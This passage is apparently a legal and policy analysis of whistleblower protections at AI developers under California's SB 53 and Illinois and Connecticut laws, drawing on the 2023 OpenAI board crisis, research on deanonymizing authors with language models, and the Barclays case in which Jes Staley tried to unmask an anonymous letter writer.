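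A special meeting is harder to hide because company bylaws normally require notice to every director, including the accused. In the hotel case, Laster accepted that inadequate notice had injured Kalisman's rights and could lead a court to invalidate the votes. The directors cannot avoid telling the accused by acting in writing instead, because Delaware law requires every director to sign a written decision. They can talk privately by telephone, but they cannot act as the board on those calls.

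The other directors have more freedom at a regular meeting. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors have no default right to advance notice of the specific topics of a regular meeting. The other directors can therefore raise the accusation without putting it on the agenda, unless the company's bylaws require such notice.

At many companies the corporate secretary, often a lawyer on the general counsel's staff, prepares board meetings by sending the notices, drafting the agenda and uploading the papers to an online portal. A request for an hour with only the independent directors and an outside law firm would make the secretary suspicious. The independent directors could arrange the discussion themselves, but they would also have to keep proper records of it.

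Leaks from a fellow director are the hardest to prevent. A director may warn the chief executive out of friendship, or because it seems unfair to investigate someone without letting them explain. Such a warning may breach the director's duty of loyalty to the company. Connecticut's ban on sharing the report would plausibly cover a director who forwards it, but may not cover one who only tells the chief executive that "someone has complained about the biology test."

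### Relatives and close colleagues

If a report accuses a chief executive whose sister sits on the board, the company must still send it to her, because the carve-out excludes only the accused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela have both served on its board. A Delaware court would very likely find that a sibling could not judge such an accusation independently, but the duty to share under SB 53 does not depend on a director's independence.

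A director whose brother is accused can withdraw from the investigation and any vote, but by then she may have read the report and told him. A co-founder or an old friend of the accused poses the same risk, and their loyalty is harder to establish than a family relationship. Stock-exchange rules on independence focus mostly on employment, payments and family ties, so a director who owes the chief executive a great deal can still satisfy them.

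### How accusations reached OpenAI's directors in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. At the time, it had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony about how accusations against Altman had reached the three independent directors.

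Toner testified, in a video played at the 2026 trial, that a starting point was a private conversation in which Sutskever confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever gave more detail in a deposition on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy posted online, the independent directors discussed Altman with him and then asked for screenshots to support what he had told them. He wrote a 52-page memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

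Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He said he had not sent it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman, so both other executives on the board had a personal interest in the matter.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports from the trial that he spent about a year gathering evidence. If a co-founder with a board seat thought he had to wait for the right directors, an engineer has good reason to ask who sits on the board before she files a report.

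The directors needed these insiders because they could not rely on Altman for information. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner testified that she was used to the board not being informed (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*).

Toner had described the secrecy in a 2024 podcast interview, though not under oath. In the transcript included in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she says two executives described their experiences to the board, mostly in October 2023, and sent screenshots and documents. The directors told almost nobody except their legal team before dismissing Altman. They believed he would do everything he could to undermine them if he had "any inkling" of their plans.

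Altman could have changed the board without knowing about the accusations. Toner said in the same interview that he was trying to push her out that October, after she had co-written a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and supported it at least at one point. If she had left, the independent directors and Sutskever would have had three votes out of five instead of four out of six. If another friend of Altman had then taken her seat, the board could have tied.

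The secrecy seems to have worked, since the directors talked for weeks and reached a decision without Altman stopping them. But Sutskever described informal discussions among a few directors, not a special committee formed with Altman's knowledge. If Altman had learned of the memo and demanded it as a director, they would have had trouble using the special-committee exception. They would have had to rely instead on adversity that they had not told him about.

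The process also lacked checking. One accusation, similar to the engineer's, was that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever heard this from Murati and did not speak to the colleague whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. He testified in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had come to see secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and he said the board's process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

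Secrecy explains only part of this. Interviewing more witnesses would have increased the risk of a leak, but Sutskever said that speaking to the people named in the memo had not occurred to him. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, later wanted Altman back and testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust, according to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Altman returned within days. Sutskever signed a letter supporting his reinstatement, and said at the trial that he had done so to keep the company from being destroyed.

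Altman disputes the accusations and told the jury he believes he is honest and trustworthy. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with him and OpenAI on 18 May 2026. But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not establish whether the memo was accurate.

These events are good evidence that directors can hear accusations against a chief executive without his knowledge, but weak evidence that an anonymous channel would achieve the same result. Sutskever sat on the board and could call the other directors himself, and Murati had the messages Altman had sent her. The directors knew who their sources were and could question them and ask for more documents. An anonymous engineer would have to rely on the handling staff to deliver her report, and on directors who had never met her to take it seriously.

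## How the accused can work out who reported

An accused leader can still work out who reported him when a carve-out withholds the text of the report and an anonymous hotline withholds the reporter's name. A chief executive, for example, might learn that a report exists from a gap in his board papers or an investigator's question, and then consider who knew enough to write it.

### The candidate set

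The candidate set is everyone who could have written a report, given what it says. For a complaint about expense claims, it might include hundreds of employees. For the engineer's report about the omitted evaluation, it is much smaller because few people knew about the failed test.

Suppose 12 people besides the chief executive knew that the company had left the result out. With no other information, he would give each of them a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 percent, of being the reporter.

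He then remembers that the engineer objected in a meeting. Suppose this makes her six times as likely to have reported him as any of the other 11. The probability that she reported him is then 6/(6 + 11), or about 35 percent.

If he also sees the report, he may notice wording typical of her three-person team. If this multiplies each team member's weight by four, the engineer now counts as 24, her two teammates as four each, and the other nine people as one each. Her share of the total is 24/41, or 59 percent.

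| Person | No clues | He remembers the objection | He also sees the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 8% | 35% | 59% |
| Each of her two teammates | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Each of the other nine | 8% | 6% | 2% |

These numbers are invented, and few chief executives would do the calculation, but one who reasons informally from the same clues will suspect the same person. Withholding the text lowers the probability that she made the report from 59 percent to 35 percent. That helps, but 35 percent is still more than four times the starting probability, because he remembers the meeting.

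The calculation assumes that he knows everyone who knew about the omission. If he thinks three more people might have heard about it, each as likely to report him as an ordinary candidate, the probability that she reported him falls to 30 percent without the text and 55 percent with it. If 40 people had known, it would be 13 percent after the meeting and 35 percent after the wording. A company that shares test results widely therefore makes its reporters harder to identify, although it may have good security reasons not to share the details of a weapons test.

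A chief executive who is 35 percent sure that the engineer made the report can leave her off the next project without proof, even though a suspicion that weak is more likely to be wrong than right. If he suspects the wrong person, a colleague who never reported anything may lose a promotion instead.

In the worst case, only one person could have made the report. The Anthropic employee who described the company's reporting line on a forum in 2024 conceded that the company couldn't do much about such cases beyond its commitments not to retaliate.

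### Who is allowed to use the channel

SB 53 requires large developers to open the anonymous channel to covered employees, but not to anyone else. If a company excludes everyone else, fewer people could have made a given report. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify internal reporters even without this restriction, and that the restriction makes it easier.

In the example, suppose only five of the 12 are covered employees: the engineer, her two teammates and two others. If nobody else can use the channel, the chief executive can ignore the other seven. The engineer's share after the meeting then rises from 35 to 60 percent, and reaches 71 percent if the chief executive also sees the wording. A company that restricts the channel probably keeps a list of who may use it, which would give him most of the candidate set.

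Opening the channel to more people protects the engineer only if some of them also knew about the omission. Contractors who helped run the weapons test would add that protection, and OpenAI's policy does let contractors file reports. Including the sales department would not help, because nobody would suspect a salesperson of knowing that the test had failed.

### Clues from the investigation

An investigator has to ask for documents and talk to people, and these requests and questions can reveal what the report contains. A request for the results of one test run on one date suggests that the reporter knew about that run. A request for the results of every safety test of the model over six months reveals much less, but the investigator then has to read them all.

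Interviews create a similar problem. The engineer's colleagues may conclude that she complained if the investigator interviews her first, or if he interviews everyone except her. The company often has to choose between concealing who reported and keeping the investigation secret. For example, the investigator could put the same questions to all 12 people in alphabetical order, which would protect the engineer better but make the chief executive more likely to hear of the investigation.

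The investigator may also need to ask the reporter for more information. OpenAI sends such requests through its Integrity Line and lets an anonymous reporter decide whether to answer or to meet the investigator. But each answer can reduce the number of people who could have made the report. If the reporter writes that she missed the Tuesday meeting and read the notes afterwards, she rules out everyone who attended. The time of her reply can also be a clue if most of the people who could have reported were on a plane then.

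The details that make an accusation credible are often ones that only a few people knew, so including them can reveal who made the report. An anonymous reporter can leave them out, but a vague report is easier to dismiss.

Access logs may be the most dangerous clue. Many companies' document systems record who opened, copied or printed a file, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep such records to help protect their models from theft. If the engineer attaches the minutes of a committee meeting, security staff may be able to look up everyone who opened them that month. If only two people did, there are only two suspects, even if the hotline conceals her identity. She would be safer describing the minutes and letting the investigator find them, or attaching only documents that she and many others open in their ordinary work.

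The chief executive would normally need someone in security to search the logs. But a search for everyone who opened a particular file is a routine request, and the person who runs it might not realize what it is for.

### Clues in the writing

Language models can also help identify an author. The studies described here cover scientific papers, online posts, interviews, stories and news articles, but not reports by employees, so their results apply only roughly to the engineer.

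In the experiment most like the engineer's situation, language models had to pick a paper's author from a list of five researchers. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave the models only the title and abstract, drawing on more than 12,000 scientific papers published in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training. When the other four candidates were experts in related work, the better model's first choice was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The researcher it picked was therefore about three times as likely to be the author as each of the other four. In the engineer's case, a clue of that strength would matter slightly less than the team's wording.

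Gloire and Mitra emphasize that the model did nearly four times as well as twenty graduate researchers who tried the same task, but this comparison deserves little weight. The researchers put the right author first only 11 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the human test.

The models were worse at telling apart people who worked on similar things. The model's shortlist averaged 2.8 names and included the author about half the time for the most closely matched experts, compared with 1.8 names and 84 percent of the time for researchers from unrelated fields. A reporter is therefore harder to identify when their colleagues all do much the same work.

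The main test also counted a paper's last-listed author as the right answer. In many fields that is the head of the laboratory, who may not have written the abstract, so the model was probably recognizing a person's usual subjects more than their prose. If a reporter is known for worrying about one particular test, a report about that test points to her even if she changes how she writes.

Facts can identify people too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the direct identifiers were removed, an AI agent that could search the web correctly named 226 of the users, or 67 percent, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would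 be harder to identify, because people who link their accounts to their real names have not tried very hard to hide.

The same researchers also tested the agent on partly redacted transcripts that Anthropic had published of its interviews with scientists about how they used AI. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct, although they could not fully verify them. These scientists were closer to a whistleblower's position, because a single conversation about their work was sometimes enough to identify them.

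Lermen and colleagues found that people were easier to identify when they had given more detail. In one test, they tried to match two sets of posts by the same person in Reddit film discussions. With the method set so that nine in ten matches were correct, it matched 3 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten. Matching was also easier with fewer candidates. The chief executive has only 12 candidates to consider, while even the smaller pools in the researchers' LinkedIn test had about a thousand.

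Lermen and colleagues argue that models matter here mainly because they are cheap, since a skilled investigator could notice the same signals. That seems right for the engineer's case too. A chief executive could always have hired an expert to compare her report with her emails, but he would have had to find one, pay them and trust them to keep quiet, whereas he can ask a language model himself in a few minutes.

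A short report gives a model less evidence of who wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could attribute a single text to its author. The model named the right author for 14 percent of 29 stories under 500 words and 43 percent of 30 stories over 4,000 words. On Reddit comments it was right about 30 percent of the time, but when the researchers repeated the test five times, only a third of the comments received the same name every time, so one answer from a model is weak evidence. The model did far better with familiar authors, so an engineer who has written a popular blog for years is more exposed than one who has published nothing.

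Rewriting can hide an author's style. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, used language models to rewrite blog posts and reviews while keeping their meaning. This lowered the attribution software's score by 60 to 70 percent, on a measure that combines how many of its matches are correct with how many authors it finds. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, also made news articles harder to attribute by rewriting them. OpenAI's hotline accepts oral reports, but Khan and colleagues warn that a transcript can reveal a speaker's style even after software has disguised the voice. A reporter who has a model rewrite her report should avoid using her work account, because the company may keep a copy of what she pasted in.

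The carve-out is most useful against clues of this kind, because a chief executive who never receives the report can't compare its text with anyone's emails or have a model analyse it.

### What companies promise about anonymity

Anthropic says it cannot identify people who use its hotline anonymously. OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" of an anonymous report to determine who sent it. Metadata are technical records such as the sender's network address. If these statements are accurate, a chief executive can't get the reporter's name by ordering someone to look it up in the hotline's records.

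Neither promise covers what the company's own computers record. If the engineer opens the hotline's website on her work laptop, the company may have a log of the visit. The Anthropic employee on the forum said the link to Anthropic's reporting platform also worked outside the company, so a reporter could use her own device.

Both are promises about what the company is able to do. A promise not to try to identify the reporter would also cover logs, writing style and guesswork. OpenAI had such a rule but dropped it in the January 2026 revision. The rule applied to officers, including the chief executive, but not to directors who had no other role at the company, and it did not protect people who wrote anonymous letters.

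The rules that remain could still stop some attempts to identify a reporter:

- OpenAI promises to respect a request for anonymity from someone who raises a safety concern through the hotline.
- Its definition of retaliation includes adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns. An open hunt for the reporter might qualify, but a quiet search of the logs might not until somebody acted on the result.
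- It lists improper system access and the misuse of personnel data as misconduct. A security engineer who searched the logs to find the reporter might break both rules, unless an order from the chief executive makes the search proper. The policy doesn't settle that.

The European appendix goes further by restricting who may learn a reporter's identity. If the law requires OpenAI to disclose it, the company promises to tell the reporter first where it legally can. These rules limit disclosure, but they do not stop authorized staff from working out for themselves who reported.

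LawAI notes that California's SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify internal whistleblowers. The best argument against a company that did so is again that the law requires a reasonable process, and a channel for anonymous reports is hardly reasonable if the company routinely unmasks the people who use it. A court might well accept that argument, but it would be less useful against a single attempt by a chief executive acting on his own.

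A complete ban would also have drawbacks, because an anonymous message might contain a threat or a lie meant to ruin someone. But an accused leader can easily persuade himself that the report about him is such a message.

### How the chief executive of Barclays tried to unmask a critic

Jes Staley became chief executive of the British bank Barclays in December 2015. The following summer he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticized him. Two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later fined him and published detailed accounts of the attempt. The dates below come from the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018).

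The letter reached a member of the board on 21 June 2016. Its author used the name "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter raised concerns about an executive Barclays had hired, the hiring process, and how Staley had dealt with concerns about the same person at a previous employer. According to the letter, copies had gone to other directors but not to Staley.

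The letter writer had in effect asked that Staley not see the letter, but it was kept from him for two days at most. Someone forwarded it to the compliance department on the day it arrived, and compliance staff treated it as a whistleblower's report. But New York's financial regulator found that senior managers also passed it among themselves, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*. By 23 June Staley had a copy, and two senior colleagues had asked him to address the board about it. He emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank the same day.

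A second letter with similar concerns arrived at the New York office on 24 June, apparently from a group of employees. Hamblin (2019) reports in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* that it was signed "Concerned FIGers", after the bank's Financial Institutions Group. The signature made the letter more credible, but it also revealed which division to suspect.

Staley thought the same people had probably written both letters, and that they were former colleagues outside Barclays. According to the PRA, he did not pursue the second letter because it might count as whistleblowing under the bank's policy, which covered employees. He thought he could pursue the first, and on 28 June he asked Group Security, which investigated threats to the bank, to find its author.

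The handling staff initially did what they should. The next day, the heads of compliance and personnel and the general counsel met him and told him that compliance might treat the letter as whistleblowing and that he should not try to find out who wrote it. He accepted this, and the whistleblowing team told Group Security to stop.

On 5 July Staley received the bank's routine monthly summary of whistleblowing cases, which included the two letters. Three days later compliance told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify an author in these circumstances. The PRA accepted that he misunderstood this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. On 11 July he told Group Security that he had clearance to resume. He did not tell compliance, the legal and personnel departments, or his fellow directors.

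Group Security sent the original envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts traced the postage. By 27 July Staley knew when and where someone had bought the postage, and how much it had cost. According to Hamblin's account of the New York regulator's order, the bank got this help because a US postal inspector was told that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved potential crime, when it was actually about hiring.

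Security then tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not identify the author. He asked whether the bank could at least reply to the person, and on 5 August it told him that it could not.

The attempt failed partly because Staley had so little information. He had an envelope and a theory that the author worked outside Barclays. The regulators criticized this theory because he had overlooked the real possibility that Barclays employees wrote both letters. His failure is not very reassuring about AI companies, because a chief executive who wanted to know who had reported an omitted evaluation would start with a short list of colleagues and might also have the company's access logs.

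Barclays' policy barred Staley from trying to identify the first letter's author. It protected the identity of anonymous whistleblowers unless the whistleblowing team had found their allegations to be false and malicious, as the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) explains. Staley believed that the letter was both, but that was for compliance to decide. The regulators held that he had a conflict of interest, as a subject of the complaint and a key witness, and that he should have kept his distance. They also pointed out that finding the first letter's author could have led him to the employees behind the second.

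The New York findings, as Hamblin reports them, are harsher. They describe Staley trying to identify who wrote each of the two letters, whereas the UK notices mention only the first. According to them, the head of the whistleblowing team also plainly told him not to try to identify the writers, and thought he had agreed. Staley resumed the search three days later. Nobody in compliance wrote down the warnings, which made it harder to establish later what he had understood.

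The board found out in early 2017, commissioned an investigation and notified the regulators. Staley apologized. In May 2018 the PRA fined him £321,230 and the FCA fined him £321,200 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Each fine was initially £458,900, a tenth of his annual pay, but was reduced by 30 percent because he settled early. Together the fines were about 14 percent of his annual pay. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus, according to Hamblin, but he remained chief executive.

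Barclays paid more than he did, agreeing in December 2018 to a $15 million penalty in New York. The state's regulator found that the bank had exempted its most senior managers and directors from annual whistleblowing training. The UK regulators also required Barclays to report to them every year until the end of 2020 on whistleblowing cases against its senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The Bank of England described these measures as the first of their kind for a regulated firm.

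## What follows if the report reaches the accused

UK regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays personally. SB 53 has no equivalent penalty for individuals because it places its duties on the developer, which would pay any penalty.

A company can wrong the engineer by showing her report to the chief executive it accuses or by punishing her for making it. California, Illinois and Connecticut all forbid the punishment, but only Connecticut clearly forbids the disclosure.

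### When the company shows him the report

Suppose the general counsel receives the engineer's report in the quarterly papers and forwards it to the chief executive, who does nothing with it. The engineer would probably never find out, because her monthly updates don't have to list who has read her report. Another director could ask, and the Attorney General could demand the emails, but each would first need a reason to suspect a leak.

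In California the company would probably face no penalty, because the carve-out does not forbid sharing the report. The bill passed by the California Legislature sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. That penalty does not cover violations of the whistleblower rules, which are in the Labor Code.

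A company could make a leak subject to that penalty by promising in its framework to withhold reports from the leaders accused in them. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it, and the promise would fit there. If the company broke the promise, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million. Unfortunately, this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against making the promise.

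The engineer could try to sue over the leak herself. Section 1107.1 lets a court award attorney's fees to someone who sues successfully over "a violation of this section", and the section includes the duty to provide a reasonable internal process. She could argue that a process is unreasonable if it delivers accusations to the people accused, and ask the court to order the company to stop. But the section does not expressly let employees sue over the process, and its rule on the burden of proof is written for cases in which the company has acted against an employee. A judge could conclude that all the remedies are for retaliation. Her case would also be weak if it rested on a single leak that had not yet harmed her.

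Illinois offers the engineer even less. The Illinois General Assembly's Act sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and also penalizes a missing audit, but again not violations of the whistleblower section. The Act also states that it creates no private right of action, so the engineer could not sue under it.

In Connecticut, the leak would be unlawful if the report qualified for the state's channel. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1,000 per violation and an injunction, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in about $1,000 a minute. The injunction is the more serious threat because a company that ignored it would be violating a court order.

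### When a California company punishes the reporter

Two sections of California's Labor Code prohibit retaliation against the engineer. Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. Leaving out the failed test violated SB 53, so she can invoke both sections.

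If the company dismisses her, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A plan to close her team that predates the report might be enough, but a bad performance review written the week after it probably would not. The general law shifts the burden in the same way. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* in 2022 that courts must use this framework for section 1102.5 claims.

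She can also ask for an injunction while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. For someone who wants to keep her job, an injunction may be worth more than money she might win years later. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

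Law firms disagree about whether section 1107.1 allows damages. Greenberg Traurig says it does, while Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says relief is limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. The second reading is closer to the text, which does not mention damages. The disagreement hardly affects the engineer, because section 1107.1 preserves her other remedies. These include section 1102.5, which allows compensatory and punitive damages, as Advocate's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* explains. The disagreement matters much more to a colleague who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, because section 1102.5 would not cover that report.

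Section 1102.5 also provides a penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee. LawAI calls this meagre beside the $1 million maximum for SB 53's other violations. Legislators had already cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The comparison is fair, but the company also risks damages, and an engineer who loses her salary and unvested shares at a leading AI company could claim far more than $10,000.

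Both sections have gaps:

- **Who received the report.** Inside the company, section 1107.1 protects disclosures only to someone with authority over the employee or to another *covered* employee who can investigate. A compliance officer with no responsibility for safety incidents may be neither. LawAI thinks the law clearly prohibits retaliation against people who qualify to use the internal channel. A court would probably agree, since it would be odd to require a channel and leave its users unprotected, but the text is less clear than that. Section 1102.5 avoids the problem by including any employee with authority to investigate.
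- **Trade secrets.** According to the text on FindLaw, section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. If the engineer sends details of a weapons test to a state agency, the company might use this against her. Section 1107.1 has no such exception.
- **Family members.** LawAI objects that SB 53 does not protect them. Section 1102.5 partly does, because an employer may not retaliate against an employee for being related to a whistleblower. This would protect the engineer's husband if he worked at the same company, but it is unlikely to help him if he worked at another laboratory that wanted to stay on good terms with hers.

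An employee can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner instead of going to court, normally within a year. *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, the California Department of Industrial Relations' June 2026 list of the retaliation laws the commissioner enforces, includes section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. The list may be out of date, because section 1107.1 mentions administrative proceedings. Until the commissioner clarifies this, a complaint should cite both sections.

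Another law on the list presumes retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days after they exercise certain rights, including rights under the Labor Code. Using SB 53's internal channel may count as exercising such a right. If it does, the presumption would help an employee if the company fired them right away, but not if it sidelined them six months later.

### Retaliation in Illinois and Connecticut

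Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation but not its rules on attorney's fees, injunctions and the burden of proof. The new Act gives employees no right to sue, so the engineer would have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new Act preserves.

Since amendments took effect in January 2025, the Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a supervisor, senior officer or board member about conduct they believe in good faith to be illegal or a substantial danger to the public. An employee who faces retaliation for such a report can sue for reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. It may be unclear whether the Act covers a report to a compliance officer who holds none of these positions.

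For Connecticut, Morrison Foerster describes enforcement by the Attorney General and mentions no suit by the employee under the new law.

| State | The company shows the accused the report | The company punishes the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no penalty, unless the company breaks its own framework (up to $1 million) | The employee can seek an injunction and legal fees, plus damages and up to $10,000 under section 1102.5 |
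| Illinois | No penalty, unless the company breaks its framework from 2028 (up to $1 million, then $3 million) | No suit under the new Act; the employee can use the Whistleblower Act |
| Connecticut | Up to $1,000 per violation and an injunction, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1,000 per violation and an injunction, if the Attorney General sues |

### Proving that he knew

The engineer's first and hardest task in a retaliation case would be to connect her dismissal to her report. She would normally have to show that someone who made or influenced the decision knew, or at least suspected, that she had reported.

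If she sues, the protections that helped her earlier help the company. If the staff followed the carve-out, the chief executive can testify that nobody gave him the report, and the distribution list will support his testimony. If she reported anonymously, the company can add that it did not know who wrote the report. She will have to identify herself to sue and may have to prove that she wrote the report, so she should keep her hotline password or case number.

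Even if all of this is true, he may still have punished her for reporting, because he can suspect her without reading the report. Even a weak suspicion can contribute to a decision, but it leaves little evidence unless he mentions it to someone.

Her lawyers would therefore look for indirect evidence, such as:

- a search of the access logs for the minutes she attached;
- a message in which the chief executive asks who has been talking to Compliance;
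- a dismissal soon after the quarterly papers went out;
- milder treatment of colleagues who had the same performance problems but had not objected to the release.

The quarterly duty may help the whistleblower here. If the head of personnel is an officer whom the report does not accuse, and that officer approves the whistleblower's dismissal, the officer cannot easily claim not to have known about the report, but could still deny knowing who wrote it.

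Proof of a leak would help the whistleblower most. The company would face no penalty for breaching the carve-out by forwarding the report to the chief executive, but the forwarded email could defeat his defence that he had never seen the report. This gives a careful general counsel a reason not to forward it, even in California.

If the accused sees the report, retaliation is easier to prove but also more likely. Most employees would rather keep their jobs than have a strong case after losing them, so reporters are not better off when the accused sees it.

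### An employee he suspects by mistake

Suppose the chief executive decides that the reporter is one of the engineer's two teammates, and dismisses him. The teammate has reported nothing.

Section 1107.1 probably does not protect him, because it bans retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. He could argue that courts must construe SB 53 liberally and that dismissing the wrong person discourages everyone else from reporting, but he would be asking a judge to protect someone who made no disclosure.

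Section 1102.5 covers him more clearly. It also bans retaliation "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information", which includes dismissing an employee to stop him from going to the authorities.

Even that wording fits the teammate awkwardly, because it applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of law, and he disclosed nothing. A sensible court would ask whether the information he supposedly disclosed would have given him reasonable cause. The engineer's information would have, since the company's published report left out a failed weapons test. If her report had instead concerned a catastrophic danger that broke no law, the teammate might have no clear protection under either section.

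### An honest report without enough evidence

The engineer needs only *good faith*, meaning honesty, to use California's internal channel. Protection from retaliation requires *reasonable cause*, which also depends on whether a reasonable person with the same information could share her belief.

If the engineer has read the failed result and compared it with the published report, she meets both standards. If she has only heard from a colleague that "the bio test went badly and they buried it", she may honestly believe him and still lack reasonable cause. LawAI describes how she could then use the channel legitimately but have no claim under section 1107.1 if someone breached her anonymity and the company retaliated. Section 1102.5 would not protect her either, because it uses the same standard. Illinois's new Act has the same mismatch, although the state's Whistleblower Act requires only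 good faith.

Accusations against a chief executive seem especially hard to support, because the best evidence is usually in messages that only he and a few others can read. But the engineer only needs reasonable cause to believe that the *company* broke the law. If the result is plainly missing and she wrongly infers that the chief executive ordered the omission when the head of testing did, section 1107.1 should still protect her.

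A stricter standard for protection is defensible, since a company should be able to act against an employee who makes reckless accusations. LawAI itself considers the reasonable cause standard friendly to whistleblowers. But an employee may not learn that legal protection requires more than an honest suspicion until someone has identified her. A channel that invites honest suspicions should warn people that the law may not protect everyone who reports one.

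### Reporting to the Attorney General

A covered employee who does not trust the internal channel can report directly to a federal authority or to the Attorney General, whose office has a whistleblower hotline. These officials do not work for the chief executive, and he has no right as a director to inspect their files.

Luskin points out that the law does not specify which Attorney General it means or whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first ambiguity is harmless because the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. The second is more serious, so an employee who wants to contact a senator should speak to a lawyer first. Going to the press is riskier still because the section does not expressly protect public disclosure.

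LawAI also criticizes the outside channels for having no confidentiality requirement. This criticism is overstated for the hotline, because callers have confidentiality during the initial review. But section 1102.7, as set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, does not define when that review ends or set any rule for afterwards. The Attorney General's office has at times read the duty more broadly. In 2015 it cited the section when it refused to release figures about the hotline. A writer in the National Law Review objected that the office had left out the words about the initial review.

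Although the public cannot request covered employees' reports, SB 53 lets the Attorney General share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the reporter's confidentiality.

The accused leader will probably hear of an outside report eventually. The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority, and an authority that investigates will have to ask the company for documents. Its request is likely to go to the general counsel. But by then outsiders will have the engineer's account in her own words, so nobody at the company can relabel it as a policy disagreement.

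Officials might also fail to understand the report. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites an AIWI survey of employees at frontier laboratories in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The article does not say how many people answered, and the respondents may have been unusually worried. It also reports that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

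### Enforcement so far

By mid-November 2026, no state appears to have announced a penalty or published guidance on how a company should treat a report that accuses one of its leaders. Connecticut's section had been in force for only six weeks, and its deadline for companies to set up the channel had not passed.

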